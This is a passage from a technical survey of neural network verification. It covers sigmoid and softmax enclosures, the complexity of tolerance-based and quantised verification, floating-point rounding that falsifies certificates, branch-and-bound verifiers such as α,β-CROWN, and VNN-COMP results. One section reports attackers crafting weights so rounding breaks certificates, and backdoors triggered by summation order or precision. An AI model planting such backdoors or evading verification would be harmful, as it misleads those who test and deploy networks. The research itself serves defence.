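For example, one could approximate the sigmoid by a function that is 0 up to $z=-2$, rises in a straight line to 1 at $z=2$, and stays at 1 after that. At $z=2$, the approximation is 1 but the sigmoid is about 0.88, so a verifier that used only the approximation would wrongly certify that the output is at least 0.9. The approximation is never off by more than 0.12, so subtracting and adding 0.12 gives an enclosure of the sigmoid. With this enclosure, the verifier can only prove that the output at $z=2$ is at least 0.88, so it correctly does not certify 0.9.

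Any approximation with a known error gives an enclosure in this way. The enclosure can be much tighter than the worst-case formula because it uses the actual weights and the range of each unit, while the formula assumes that all errors are as large as possible and in the same direction.

### Verification with a tolerance

Exact questions about sigmoid networks are difficult because it can be hard to tell whether two real numbers are equal or just extremely close. If we accept a small error in the answer, the link to Tarski's problem disappears. The slope of a sigmoid network is bounded, so an algorithm can evaluate the network on a fine enough grid of inputs and find its largest output to any accuracy. The algorithm always finishes, though it may take exponential time.

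Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use the slope more efficiently. If the output changes by at most $K$ times the change in the input, then one evaluation at $y$ shows that the output at $x$ is at least $N(y)-K|x-y|$. Several evaluations together give a sawtooth lower bound. The algorithm repeatedly evaluates the network where this bound is lowest, which raises the bound there, and stops when the bound's minimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest output found. For several input variables, it nests one such search inside another.

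The method works for sigmoid, tanh and softmax as well as ReLU. In one test, eight pixels in an image of a handwritten zero could take any value, and the method bounded the network's confidence between 74.36% and 99.98%, with a tolerance of 0.05. But in the worst case, a search over one input from 0 to 1 needs about $K/(2\varepsilon)$ evaluations, and nested searches over $n$ inputs need roughly that number to the power of $n$. To save time, Ruan and colleagues also estimate $K$ from the slopes seen so far and add a safety factor. If the network is steeper between the sampled points, this estimate is too small and the bound may be false.

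They also state that reachability with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is NP-complete for networks with limited slope. Their hardness proof builds a network that uses ReLU units to split each input into its positive and negative parts. For each clause, the network adds the positive parts of the unnegated variables and the negative parts of the negated ones. Its output is minus the smallest clause value.

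If the formula is satisfiable, some input of $\pm1$s makes every clause value at least 1, so the output can be $-1$ or lower. If it is unsatisfiable, every input leaves some clause at 0, so the output is always 0. Ruan and colleagues ask whether the output can reach 0, but the all-zero input always gives 0, so they should ask whether the output can be negative. With this correction, the smallest outputs in the two cases differ by at least 1, so estimating the smallest output with any fixed error below $\tfrac12$ is NP-hard.

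Their argument for membership in NP uses a search whose number of steps grows with $1/\varepsilon$, which is exponential in the number of digits of $\varepsilon$. A simpler certificate is an input rounded to about $\log_2(K/\varepsilon)$ binary digits, plus a few more if there are many inputs. This rounding changes the output by less than the tolerance, and the checker evaluates the network approximately. This works for any activation that an algorithm can compute to $p$ digits in time polynomial in $p$.

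With a tolerance, the question needs careful wording, since an approximate calculation cannot decide borderline cases. *Iterated Narrow Networks*, the paper on networks of width 4, uses a "promise" version:

- The answer must be "yes" if some permitted input has an output within $\delta$ of the target region.
- It must be "no" if every permitted input has an output more than $2\delta$ away.
- Between these cases, either answer is acceptable.

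A checker that computes outputs to within $\delta/4$ can accept a proposed input if its computed output is within $1.5\delta$ of the region. This threshold works because some input has a computed distance of at most $1.25\delta$ in a "yes" case, while every input has a computed distance of more than $1.75\delta$ in a "no" case.

The meaning of $\delta$ depends on the scale of the output. If we multiply the last layer's weights by 1,000, the same $\delta$ is 1,000 times stricter relative to the original output. Isac and colleagues distinguish a tolerance on the final output from a tolerance on every neuron. The error formula relates the two. In the five-layer example, an error of up to $\delta$ in every neuron can produce an error of up to $341\delta$ in the final layer.

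### Narrow networks with smooth activations

In November 2026, *Iterated Narrow Networks* proved that the promise version is NP-complete for networks of width 6 with any common smooth activation. These include sigmoid, tanh, softplus, the smooth ReLU variants GELU and Swish, and ELU, which replaces the flat part of ReLU with $e^z-1$. More generally, the theorem holds for any continuous, non-polynomial activation that has a continuous nonzero slope near some point. The activation and a bound on its slope over any bounded interval must also be computable in polynomial time.

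The proof starts from a ReLU network of width 4 in which each layer changes only one of four stored numbers. In the smooth network, four units copy the stored numbers and two more approximate the ReLU that computes the new value. A smooth activation can copy a number because it is almost linear over a short range. For example, $\tanh(0.01x)/0.01$ differs from $x$ by less than 0.00004 when $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$.

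Each move to the next base-4 digit multiplies the stored number by 4, so a copying error of $\varepsilon$ grows to about $4^k\varepsilon$ after $k$ steps. When $k$ is polynomial in the size of the input, the reduction can use an $\varepsilon$ far enough below $4^{-k}$ to keep the final error at most $\delta/4$. Writing such an $\varepsilon$ takes only polynomially many digits.

Outputs that were within $\delta$ of the target region are now within $1.25\delta$, and outputs that were more than $2\delta$ away are now more than $1.75\delta$ away. If we enlarge the target region by $\delta$ and use the new tolerance $\delta/4$, the two thresholds become $1.25\delta$ and $1.5\delta$, so every answer stays the same.

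A tolerance therefore makes the problem decidable for these activations, but not tractable unless P = NP. If the network runs repeatedly and the number of steps is written in binary, $k$ can be exponential, so $4^{-k}$ can have exponentially many digits. In that case, the complexity of the smooth version is open. The theorem does not cover softmax or attention layers.

### Which activations can a semidefinite program encode?

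The semidefinite relaxation of ReLU starts from quadratic conditions that describe ReLU exactly, and it loses accuracy only when it drops the rank-one condition. Quadratic conditions can also describe some other activations exactly. In the table, $t$ is the unit's weighted sum, $h$ is its output, and $q$ is an extra unknown.

| Activation | Exact conditions |
|---|---|
| Absolute value | $h\ge0,\;\;h^2=t^2$ |
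| Leaky ReLU, the larger of $t$ and $0.1t$ | $h\ge t,\;\;h\ge0.1t,\;\;(h-t)(h-0.1t)=0$ |
| Maximum of two values $a$ and $b$ | $h\ge a,\;\;h\ge b,\;\;(h-a)(h-b)=0$ |
| Square | $h=t^2$ |
| Cube | $q=t^2,\;\;h=qt$ |
| $1/(1+t^2)$ | $q=t^2,\;\;h+qh=1$ |
| Sigmoid, tanh, softplus, GELU, Swish, ELU | none |

With enough extra unknowns, quadratic conditions can describe any function whose graph is given by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The sigmoid is not such a function. As $t$ decreases, $s(t)$ approaches zero faster than any power of $1/|t|$ without reaching it, which no function defined by polynomials can do. The other activations in the last row approach a constant in the same way. Quadratic conditions cannot describe the sigmoid exactly even on a short interval, because any polynomial equation it satisfied there would hold everywhere. A semidefinite program therefore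 has to enclose these activations between simpler bounds, which adds a second source of looseness.

Softmax turns a classifier's scores $y_1,\dots,y_m$ into probabilities,

$$p_j=\frac{e^{y_j}}{e^{y_1}+\dots+e^{y_m}},$$

so it contains exponentials and also makes each output depend on every score. For ordinary robustness we can ignore a softmax in the last layer, because the label with the highest score also has the highest probability. It matters when the property is about the probabilities themselves. Qin and colleagues consider a classifier that may confuse a hamster with a mouse but should rarely make a worse mistake. They give each label $j$ a distance $d_j$ from the true one and require the average distance $\sum_j p_jd_j$ to be at most $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by the denominator gives

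$$\sum_j e^{y_j}(d_j-\varepsilon)\le0,$$

in which each exponential depends on only one score. They then enclose each exponential between its own curve and the straight line joining its end points. If a score lies between 0 and 1, this allows values from 1.65 to 1.86 at the midpoint, where the true value is 1.65.

An attention layer applies softmax inside the network and multiplies the resulting probabilities by other hidden values. Quadratic conditions describe those products exactly, but the probabilities still need an enclosure. Lightning self-attention has no softmax and computes a polynomial, so quadratic conditions can describe the whole layer.

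## What changes in finite-precision arithmetic?

Most of the proofs so far assume exact real numbers, but computers round. A deployed network usually stores its numbers in float32, a format with 24 significant binary digits, or as integers of 8 bits or fewer. Rounding causes errors much like those from replacing an activation, and later layers can magnify both. Rounding also makes a result depend on the order of operations.

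### A sum that depends on its order

Just above $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$, float32 can represent only even integers. Adding 1 to this number gives the same number back, so

$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)-16{,}777{,}216=0,\qquad (16{,}777{,}216-16{,}777{,}216)+1=1.$$

If a classifier chooses its label by checking whether this sum exceeds $\tfrac12$, two machines that add the terms in different orders will disagree.

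In ordinary networks, rounding errors are far smaller and matter only when two labels nearly tie, but a certified region can contain near-ties. Suppose the correct label's smallest lead anywhere in the region around an image is $10^{-9}$. A complete verifier that assumes exact arithmetic certifies the image, but if rounding changes the scores by $10^{-7}$, the deployed network may choose the wrong label where the lead is smallest.

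### Which hardness results survive?

Rounding can remove preimages or add them. With two binary digits after the point, $3x=1$ has no solution, because $x=0.25$ gives 0.75 and the next representable number, 0.5, gives 1.5. But an integer unit that halves its input and rounds down outputs 2 for both 4 and 5.

Membership in NP becomes easier to prove. An input now has finitely many digits, so it can serve as the certificate, which the checker verifies by running the network exactly as the hardware would. If the hardware computes rounded sigmoid values quickly, this works even for sigmoid units, and Tarski's problem does not arise.

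*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that reachability for ReLU networks remains NP-complete in fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. The 3-SAT reduction of Sälzer and Lange needs only the constants 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1 and enough digits to count the clauses. In floating point, its gadget $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12$ also accepts inputs such as $10^{-20}$, which are too small to change $\tfrac12$ when subtracted from it. These inputs have the same effect as 0 in the rest of the network, so the reduction still works.

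With integers, inversion is hard even without ReLUs. Take a collection of sets, and let $x_i$ be 1 if we choose the $i$th set and 0 otherwise. A linear network can count how many chosen sets contain each element. Reaching the output $(1,\dots,1)$ means covering every element exactly once, which is an NP-complete problem. If the inputs could be any real numbers between 0 and 1, finding the input would be a linear program.

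Other results need unlimited precision. For large formulas, the proof for one-input networks of width 4 uses numbers too small for any fixed format to store. A one-input float32 network has at most $2^{32}$ different inputs, so a computer can try them all. The undecidability result for networks that run repeatedly also fails in a fixed format, because four 32-bit numbers have only $2^{128}$ combinations and every run eventually repeats itself.

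### Numbers with exponentially many bits

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, prove that verifying quantised networks, which use low-precision numbers, is PSPACE-hard for bit-level specifications. These specifications can apply "and", "or" and "not" to numbers bit by bit. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger than either.

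The proof starts from logical formulas that mix "for every" and "for some", such as "for every $u$ there is an $e$ different from $u$". It turns each variable into a number with one bit for each case. In this example, the left bit is for the case $u=0$ and the right bit is for $u=1$. So $u$ becomes the constant 01, and $e$ becomes an unknown two-bit number that lists the choice of $e$ in each case. The specification requires the two numbers to differ in every position, so $e=10$ works.

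If the formula instead says that a single $e$ differs from every $u$, the choice of $e$ must be the same in both cases. The network then allows only 00 and 11, and neither differs from 01 in both positions.

With 100 "for every" variables, each number needs $2^{100}$ bits, more than any computer could store. The problem statement remains short because it gives this width in binary, which takes 101 digits, and because a single bitwise operation in the specification acts on all $2^{100}$ cases.

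Henzinger and colleagues presented the theorem as an explanation for why verifiers handle smaller quantised networks than real-valued ones. They also noted that their specifications are richer than the linear inequalities people normally check. Alsmann and colleagues argue that the richer specifications, and not quantisation, cause the extra difficulty. Their classification shows that the width matters too:

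| Network and number format | Linear specifications | Bit-level specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width given separately in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point with a fixed exponent width, precision given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, both widths given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

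The table covers reachability, so its NP entries become coNP for verification. In the first row, every weight is written with all the bits of the format, so the format's bit width cannot be exponentially larger than the network's description. The input is therefore a short certificate, even for bit-level specifications.

Fixed-point problems stay in PSPACE because an algorithm can add numbers column by column, storing only its position and the carries, however long the numbers are. Floating-point addition first shifts one number to line up the digits. If the exponents can be very large, digits that belong in the same column may be exponentially far apart, and this method would have to store everything in between. A fixed exponent width puts a fixed limit on the shift. Whether the general floating-point problem is also in PSPACE is open.

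The proof for linear specifications assumes that rounding the weights to the format takes polynomial time. This assumption fails for some formats when the problem gives their width in binary. For example, rounding $\tfrac13$ to $2^{100}$ binary digits gives a number too long to write out, and after rounding, $x-\tfrac13$ is zero only at that number. The NP entries in the last three rows therefore need a further argument for exponentially wide formats, but not for the formats that computers use.

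For an 8-bit network, then, the PSPACE result does not explain why verification is slow. Henzinger and colleagues also give a more practical reason, which is that rounding turns the sloping piece of each ReLU into a staircase. Fixing the activation pattern no longer makes the network linear, so linear programming is much less useful.

### Certificates that fail on the deployed network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether the certificates of a complete verifier, MIPVerify, hold for real software. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 and ran each with five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution operation. For each network, they took 32 certified images and darkened them until MIPVerify could only just certify them. They then searched the certified region for an image that the software labelled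 differently.

They found one in 82 of the 320 cases. The number varied by implementation, from 8 of 64 cases for one graphics-card method to 32 of 64 for a faster method with larger rounding errors. A certificate for a network may therefore hold for one implementation and fail for another.

A loose relaxation gives some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard also built a network that CROWN wrongly certified for all five implementations. Verifiers often combine consecutive layers whose units are always on into one matrix, which leaves the exact function unchanged. The deployed software computes the layers separately, so it rounds differently.

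Rounding inside the verifier causes errors too. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an earlier certifier could compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for a network with very small weights, which would mean that the network's output never changes. Their own certifier uses exact fractions, and they proved its code correct. It certifies an image if the leading score exceeds every other score by more than the size of the perturbation times a bound on how fast the gap between the two scores can change. The proof still assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

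*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this assumption matters. On three normally trained float32 networks, it found false certificates only for perturbations of about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. At the usual sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, its search refuted no certificate for any test image. The search was incomplete, but it suggests that rounding rarely matters for normally trained networks certified with some slack.

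The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray altered each network so that large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave a rounding error behind, as in the sum above. This lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of these certificates, along with 204 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10, which is 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's certificates.

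An attacker can also use the computing environment as the trigger for a backdoor. Murray reports that Szász and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by the order of summation or the numerical precision rather than by a special input. Testing such a network on one machine may reveal nothing about how it behaves on another.

### Allowing for the rounding error

Certifying for a slightly larger perturbation than necessary is not a reliable fix, because an attacker can make the rounding errors larger. Murray bounds the rounding error for every input in the region and adds that bound to the lead that the top score must have. A proof assistant checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted.

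The table shows the share of test images that the normally trained networks classify correctly and the certifier certifies. The results in the last column come from measuring some of the errors with a more precise run of the network instead of assuming worst-case errors.

| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | float32, worst-case errors | float32, some errors measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
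| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the bound on the rounding error grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the perturbation than handwritten characters are. A network with the same architecture, trained on handwritten characters, lost less than one percentage point, so the size of the network is not the cause. The correction causes no loss with 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers the method certifies no images.

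Relaxations can lose even more accuracy. ERAN, a verifier that bounds each unit between two lines, kept only 7.3% of its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Murray accounted for just part of the float32 rounding error. The allowance for rounding error in each multiplication builds up through the layers.

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the error by making every activation a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$. Every exact weighted sum is then a multiple of $s_0s_1$. If the computed sum is wrong by at most $E$ and $s_0s_1>2E$, rounding it to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact value. Every implementation then gives the same result, but the verifier has to handle a quantised network.

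### Verifying the code itself

A verifier can also model the exact bits the computer produces. Henzinger and colleagues did this for an MNIST network with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers by translating its integer operations into a logical formula. Their solver decided all 99 robustness questions for the smallest perturbation and 54 of 97 for the largest, while the best earlier method they tested decided 92 and 1, respectively.

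Floating-point code is harder to handle because rounding can break a basic property of even a single activation function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ increases. In float32, it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x \approx 15.000003$.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) collects 912 small C programs, ranging from single activations to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check and an expected answer. The paper tests eight general-purpose software verifiers, allowing each 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, and reached no decision on the rest.

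Most of the 225 wrong answers were false alarms, but one verifier reported ten unsafe programs as safe. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, and 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Its 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while its 2026 version gave only 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

The success rate fell quickly as size increased. On average, the verifiers correctly answered 42% of questions about single layers, 3% of those about control networks trained by reinforcement learning, and none of those about a set of networks that estimate probability densities.

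For 96 of the programs, Manino and colleagues turned logical formulas into networks with gadgets like those in the NP-hardness proofs. The verifier ESBMC solved 16, all with five or eight variables. Eight variables have only 256 truth assignments, so anyone with the original formula could check them all almost instantly, but ESBMC had to reason about floating-point inputs without the information that only 0 and 1 mattered.

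Another 96 programs contain networks with a single input. The researchers found the correct answers by running each network on all of the roughly 2.15 billion float32 numbers from $-2$ to 3. ESBMC solved six of the 96 programs.

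## How do verifiers perform in spite of the hardness?

General-purpose software verifiers decided few questions about neural network code, but tools built for networks do much better. In the 2026 round of an annual competition, the best tool decided about 94% of the questions in the main track. Like most of the other entrants, it combines convex relaxations with branch-and-bound search.

### Branch and bound

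Suppose we want to prove that a network's output always stays below some limit. The verifier uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the output. If the bound is below the limit, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input for which the network's output reaches the limit. If it finds none, it splits the problem into two cases and repeats the procedure on each, until it finds a counterexample or proves the property in every case.

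Verifiers commonly split the input box in half or split on an undecided unit, one whose weighted sum might be positive or negative. To split on a unit, the verifier requires the sum to be at least zero in one case and at most zero in the other.

The M-shaped gadget from the 3-SAT reduction shows why this helps. For an input between $-2$ and $2$,

$$g(x)=\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)-2\sigma(x-1)-2\sigma(-x-1)$$

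has a maximum of 1. The triangle relaxation allows the first two units to output $(x+2)/2$ and $(2-x)/2$, which add up to 2. At $x=0$ the other two units can be zero, so the bound is 2. This is too high to prove that the output stays below 1.5.

Splitting on the first unit gives two cases. If $x\ge0$, then $\sigma(x)=x$, and the second and fourth units are off. Only $\sigma(x-1)$ is undecided, and the triangle requires it to be at least 0 and at least $x-1$. The bound is therefore the largest value of $x-2\max(0,x-1)$, which is 1. By symmetry, the case $x\le0$ also gives 1, which completes the proof. The gap came from averaging the network's behaviour on both sides of zero, and each case contains only one side.

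If a network has $n$ inputs and outputs the sum of their $n$ gadgets, its true maximum is $n$ and the triangle bound is $2n$. Splitting on the sign of one input lowers the bound by 1 in both cases. To prove that the output stays below $n+\tfrac12$ with such splits, the verifier must split on every input in every case, which produces $2^n$ cases, or about a million for 20 inputs and a trillion for 40. A different verifier could treat these gadgets separately because their inputs never interact, but in a 3-SAT network the clause units make the inputs interact.

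$k$ undecided units lead to at most $2^k$ cases. A linear program settles any case in which every unit is decided, so the search is complete given enough time.

A verifier's performance depends heavily on which unit it splits first, and verifiers use heuristics to choose. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, also use these heuristics to select which units to relax jointly. Joint relaxation can overcome the single-neuron barrier but takes too long to apply to every unit. On digit classifiers, relaxing only the selected units jointly helped the verifier Marabou solve 49% more problems in 17% less time.

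### How α,β-CROWN works

The verifier α,β-CROWN has won the competition every year since 2021. Like other fast verifiers, it mostly bounds each undecided unit between two lines instead of solving linear programs. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line gives the bound $h\ge\alpha t$, where $t$ is the unit's weighted sum. This bound is valid for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

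The slope can make a large difference. In the case $x\ge0$ above, the lower line gives

$$g(x)\le x-2\alpha(x-1).$$

For $x$ between 0 and 2, the right-hand side can reach 2 if $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, but if $\alpha=\tfrac12$ it equals 1, the true maximum, for every such $x$. The verifier improves the slopes by gradient descent.

The β in the name refers to the splits. If a case requires some weighted sum $z$ to be at least zero, then adding $\beta z$ to an upper bound keeps the bound valid for any $\beta\ge0$. A good choice of $\beta$ cancels terms that made the bound loose. The verifier adjusts $\beta$ together with the slopes.

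The bound computations consist of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. But each case needs its own slopes, which take up memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports that, for a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, ten rounds of splitting covered 49,888 cases, whose slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

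The paper's main experiment divides a network's weights between two graphics processors. Without branch and bound, this reduced the peak memory on each processor by 34–39% for wide networks and left the bounds unchanged. With branch and bound, it saved no memory, because the weights were a small part of the total memory use. Dividing the slopes or the cases between processors might help more, but the paper leaves both to future work.

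### Competition results

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 16 sets of problems in its main track. The 2026 contest had 24. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Nearly a third of the questions concern tiny sentence classifiers, and without these α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91%. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 answers.

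The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Synthetic lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
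| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The time limit per question was 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers, about 100 seconds for CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the transformers, and 20 minutes on average for VGG16. Each tool ran on one rented machine with at most one GPU.

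These percentages do not measure performance on typical inputs. The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer problems exclude images that a simple verifier could already certify, which makes the sets harder. But the participants chose the main-track problems by vote and could tune their tools to them.

The traffic-sign networks use weights and activations of only $+1$ and $-1$. The verifier found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions, but no tool proved any of these properties. The transformers are small, but the products and softmax in their attention layers make them difficult to verify. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the next best tool reported 123. This result is hard to interpret because the organisers do not check proofs. They check only counterexamples, by running the network, and this set contains almost no images with known counterexamples,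 so a faulty verifier that always answered "safe" would probably get full marks.

The competition also included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, using gadgets like those in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all of them. Modern SAT solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily, so the result is consistent with NP-hardness. Solvers can fail on larger encoded problems, as with the network that encodes the MD5 hash function.

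### Verification as part of another task

Some applications require answering many verification questions in a row. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to look for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task. The algorithm removes components one at a time, each only after the verifier proves that the circuit's output without it stays close to the full network's output for every input near some chosen images.

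For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the verified search took 50 minutes on average to find one circuit. Checking only a sample of inputs took a quarter of a second and gave circuits of similar size, but only 46.5% of them stayed close to the network throughout the region. For the digit classifier, the verified search took about 10 minutes, and only 19.2% of the sampled circuits passed the same test. Verification therefore revealed many failures that sampling missed, though on networks far smaller than those interpretability researchers most want to understand.

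### Why these questions are easier than the worst case

Most image questions allow only tiny changes. For the transformers, each pixel may change by at most $\tfrac1{255}$, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A small region usually crosses the switching boundaries of few units, so most units are decided before the search starts. For example, if the input to the M-shaped gadget ranges only from 0.2 to 0.6, all four units are decided and the first bound is exact. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved that small regions do not help in the worst case, but the networks in their proof have switching boundaries exactly where the region is.

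Other questions cover a large region but have few inputs. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which can range over a whole square, and α,β-CROWN answered every question about them. Splitting the input box into smaller boxes works well with two inputs, but with 3,072 inputs, halving each range once would create $2^{3072}$ boxes.

The ReluSplitter problem set tests the effect of undecided units directly. It contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, along with some of the original networks. Ladner and colleagues describe the rewritten problems as harder to verify. The two leading tools still solved all 120 questions in the set, but PyRAT, which placed third overall, solved only 78%.

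### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also make verification easier with a form of certified training that uses interval bounds. The method bounds the network's scores over all permitted changes to each training image and trains on the worst scores those bounds allow. The best current methods combine this with training on attacked images, and the relative weight of the two controls how much ordinary accuracy the developer gives up.

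Ladner and colleagues report how such networks perform when α,β-CROWN has 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images.

| Largest pixel change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

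Ordinary training reaches well over 95% accuracy on the same dataset, so the guarantee lowers accuracy considerably, especially for the larger perturbation. The wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one but has more than twice as many timeouts. Since a timeout counts as a failure, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

The competition included 60 questions about these classifiers and similar ones, with extra weight on the slow cases. Even the winner answered only 38.

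Giving a verifier more time often improves the results little. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared training methods by the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy that each could reach. On CIFAR-10, reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left these combinations unchanged, and for one method it cut the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. One would expect this small effect on accuracy from a search that can double with each split, because ten times as much computation then allows only three or four more levels of splitting.

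### The distance to large language models

The largest network in the main track, VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Large language models had already reached about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many, by July 2025, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2. The competition's vision transformers are a fairer comparison, since language models are transformers too. Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the larger of these vision transformers, and the best credible result on the vision transformers left more than a third of the questions open.

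The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to language. They recognise when a user asks for medical advice or asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes this list as input. The permitted inputs form the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. A counterexample can also be hard to interpret, because it may not correspond to any sentence.
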